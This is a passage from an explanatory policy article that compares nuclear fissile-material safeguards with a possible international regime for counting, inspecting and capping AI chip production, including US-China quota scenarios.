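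This system mostly covers countries without nuclear weapons. Only about 10 of the world's 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium are under international safeguards or monitoring. A cut-off treaty would have to bring inspectors into plants in nuclear-armed countries, and a chip agreement would likewise have to start with the most powerful countries. One small precedent is a 1997 agreement that allows American inspectors to monitor about 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium, though the International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks they are probably not doing so now.

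### How do chips compare?

The table assumes, as before, that owners retire a fifth of their chips each year.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Plants to inspect | About 40 enrichment and reprocessing plants in 15 countries, some not running | Perhaps 40 logic, memory and packaging plants |
| Permitted uses | Reactor fuel, research and submarines | Nearly every kind of AI work |
| Measurement | Gases, liquids and powders, with unavoidable error | Countable wafers, dies and packages, with uncertain yields |
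| Lost after ten years | 0.03% of plutonium-239 | 89% of chips |
| Amount that matters | Fixed by physics, though experts dispute the figure | Falls as algorithms improve |
| Commercial demand | Small for HEU and separated plutonium | Very large and growing |

The number of plants is similar, but the chip supply chain is more concentrated. A country can build its own centrifuges to enrich uranium, as Pakistan did, but it still depends heavily on a few foreign suppliers to make advanced chips.

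An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make HEU, much as a fab can make both phone and AI chips. But the cut-off treaty would ban production only for weapons, and a country could make as much plutonium as it liked for peaceful purposes. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, about 5,500 significant quantities, all of it under international safeguards. The treaty is therefore more like a system for tracking chips than a cap on producing them. Chips are also harder to divide by purpose, because the same finished chip can train a medical model or a dangerous one.

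Chips are easier to count than plutonium. Inspectors can number each wafer, whereas plutonium solution can be left in a plant's pipes, where it is hard to measure. The main uncertainty is yield, the share of dies that work, and a fab can reduce that uncertainty by keeping its failed dies for inspectors to count.

Technical change makes the nuclear comparison much weaker. The IAEA can use the same significant quantities for decades because physics determines how much plutonium a weapon needs, but a chip agreement could not keep its thresholds fixed for that long. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, then after three years inspectors would have to detect a diversion 43 times smaller, even if their methods had not improved.

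The most important difference may be commercial demand. Owners of plutonium often have trouble getting rid of it. The United Kingdom, for example, has 116.8 tonnes of its own civilian plutonium and decided in 2025 to prepare it for permanent disposal. Under a chip cap, companies and governments would have to give up something they badly want, which the nuclear powers did not have to do when they stopped producing fissile material.

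### Who has the stock?

A freeze on chip production would put China in a position like Pakistan's. At the end of 2026, the United States has perhaps 36 million H100-equivalents and China about 5 million. China could argue, as Pakistan does, that a limit on new production mainly protects the country that produced or bought the most before the limit began.

But chips wear out, so the existing stock matters less each year. The United States has 13 times as much military plutonium as China, and a production ban would leave that ratio almost unchanged for centuries. With chips, the ratio would depend on the quotas. Suppose governments froze output at 30 million H100-equivalents a year and let the United States and China each buy a third. After five years the American stock would be about 45 million and the Chinese stock about 35 million, so the American stock would have gone from seven times the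 Chinese stock to less than a third larger. A complete ban on production would preserve the sevenfold ratio, though the absolute gap would fall from 31 million to about 10 million over the same five years.

The argument about old chips would therefore quickly become an argument about new ones. China would want quotas that let it catch up, and the United States would want quotas that preserved its lead. They could not easily postpone the question, as Shannon did, because a cap can't begin without numbers. The MIRI draft does postpone it by making the cap a reserve power. Its council would at first need agreement from only two governments instead of 65, but those two have the most to argue about.

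Governments could reach one agreement covering existing chips and quotas for new ones. For example, the United States could accept a smaller quota in return for keeping its existing chips, or China could accept a temporary disadvantage if its quota rose on a fixed schedule. Nuclear negotiators have less room for such a bargain, because plutonium lasts so long that a country with a small stock can catch up only by producing more or persuading others to destroy theirs.

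### What chip inspectors could copy

The most useful practice to borrow from nuclear safeguards is to start with declared facilities and strengthen the rules later. According to Baker, the first IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors. During the 1960s they expanded to all of a country's declared nuclear plants, and after safeguards failed in Iraq, many countries accepted measures to find undeclared ones. Governments once considered unannounced inspections an unacceptable violation of sovereignty, but under the newer agreements, inspectors at a declared site can sometimes demand access with two hours' notice or less. Chip inspectors could likewise start by counting finished packages and later ask for access to wafer and yield records.

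Planning inspections before a plant opens also helps. At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, the IAEA worked with the builders to install its own instruments during construction. Governments could do the same at fabs under construction in Arizona and Japan, where cameras and automatic wafer counters would be cheaper to install now than after production begins.

Inspectors would need different methods to find secret plants than to monitor declared ones. Baker found no sign that any country had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the IAEA's standard safeguards. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of undeclared facilities mainly from intelligence agencies. Chip inspectors would depend on such tips even more, because Baker sees no obvious AI equivalent of the particles that reveal an enrichment plant.

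Chip inspectors might at least have more time to detect cheating. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, because a prepared country could turn it into a weapon within weeks. A country that secretly obtained 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run. Better algorithms would shorten that time, so a detection deadline that was safe when governments signed the agreement might be too late a few years later.
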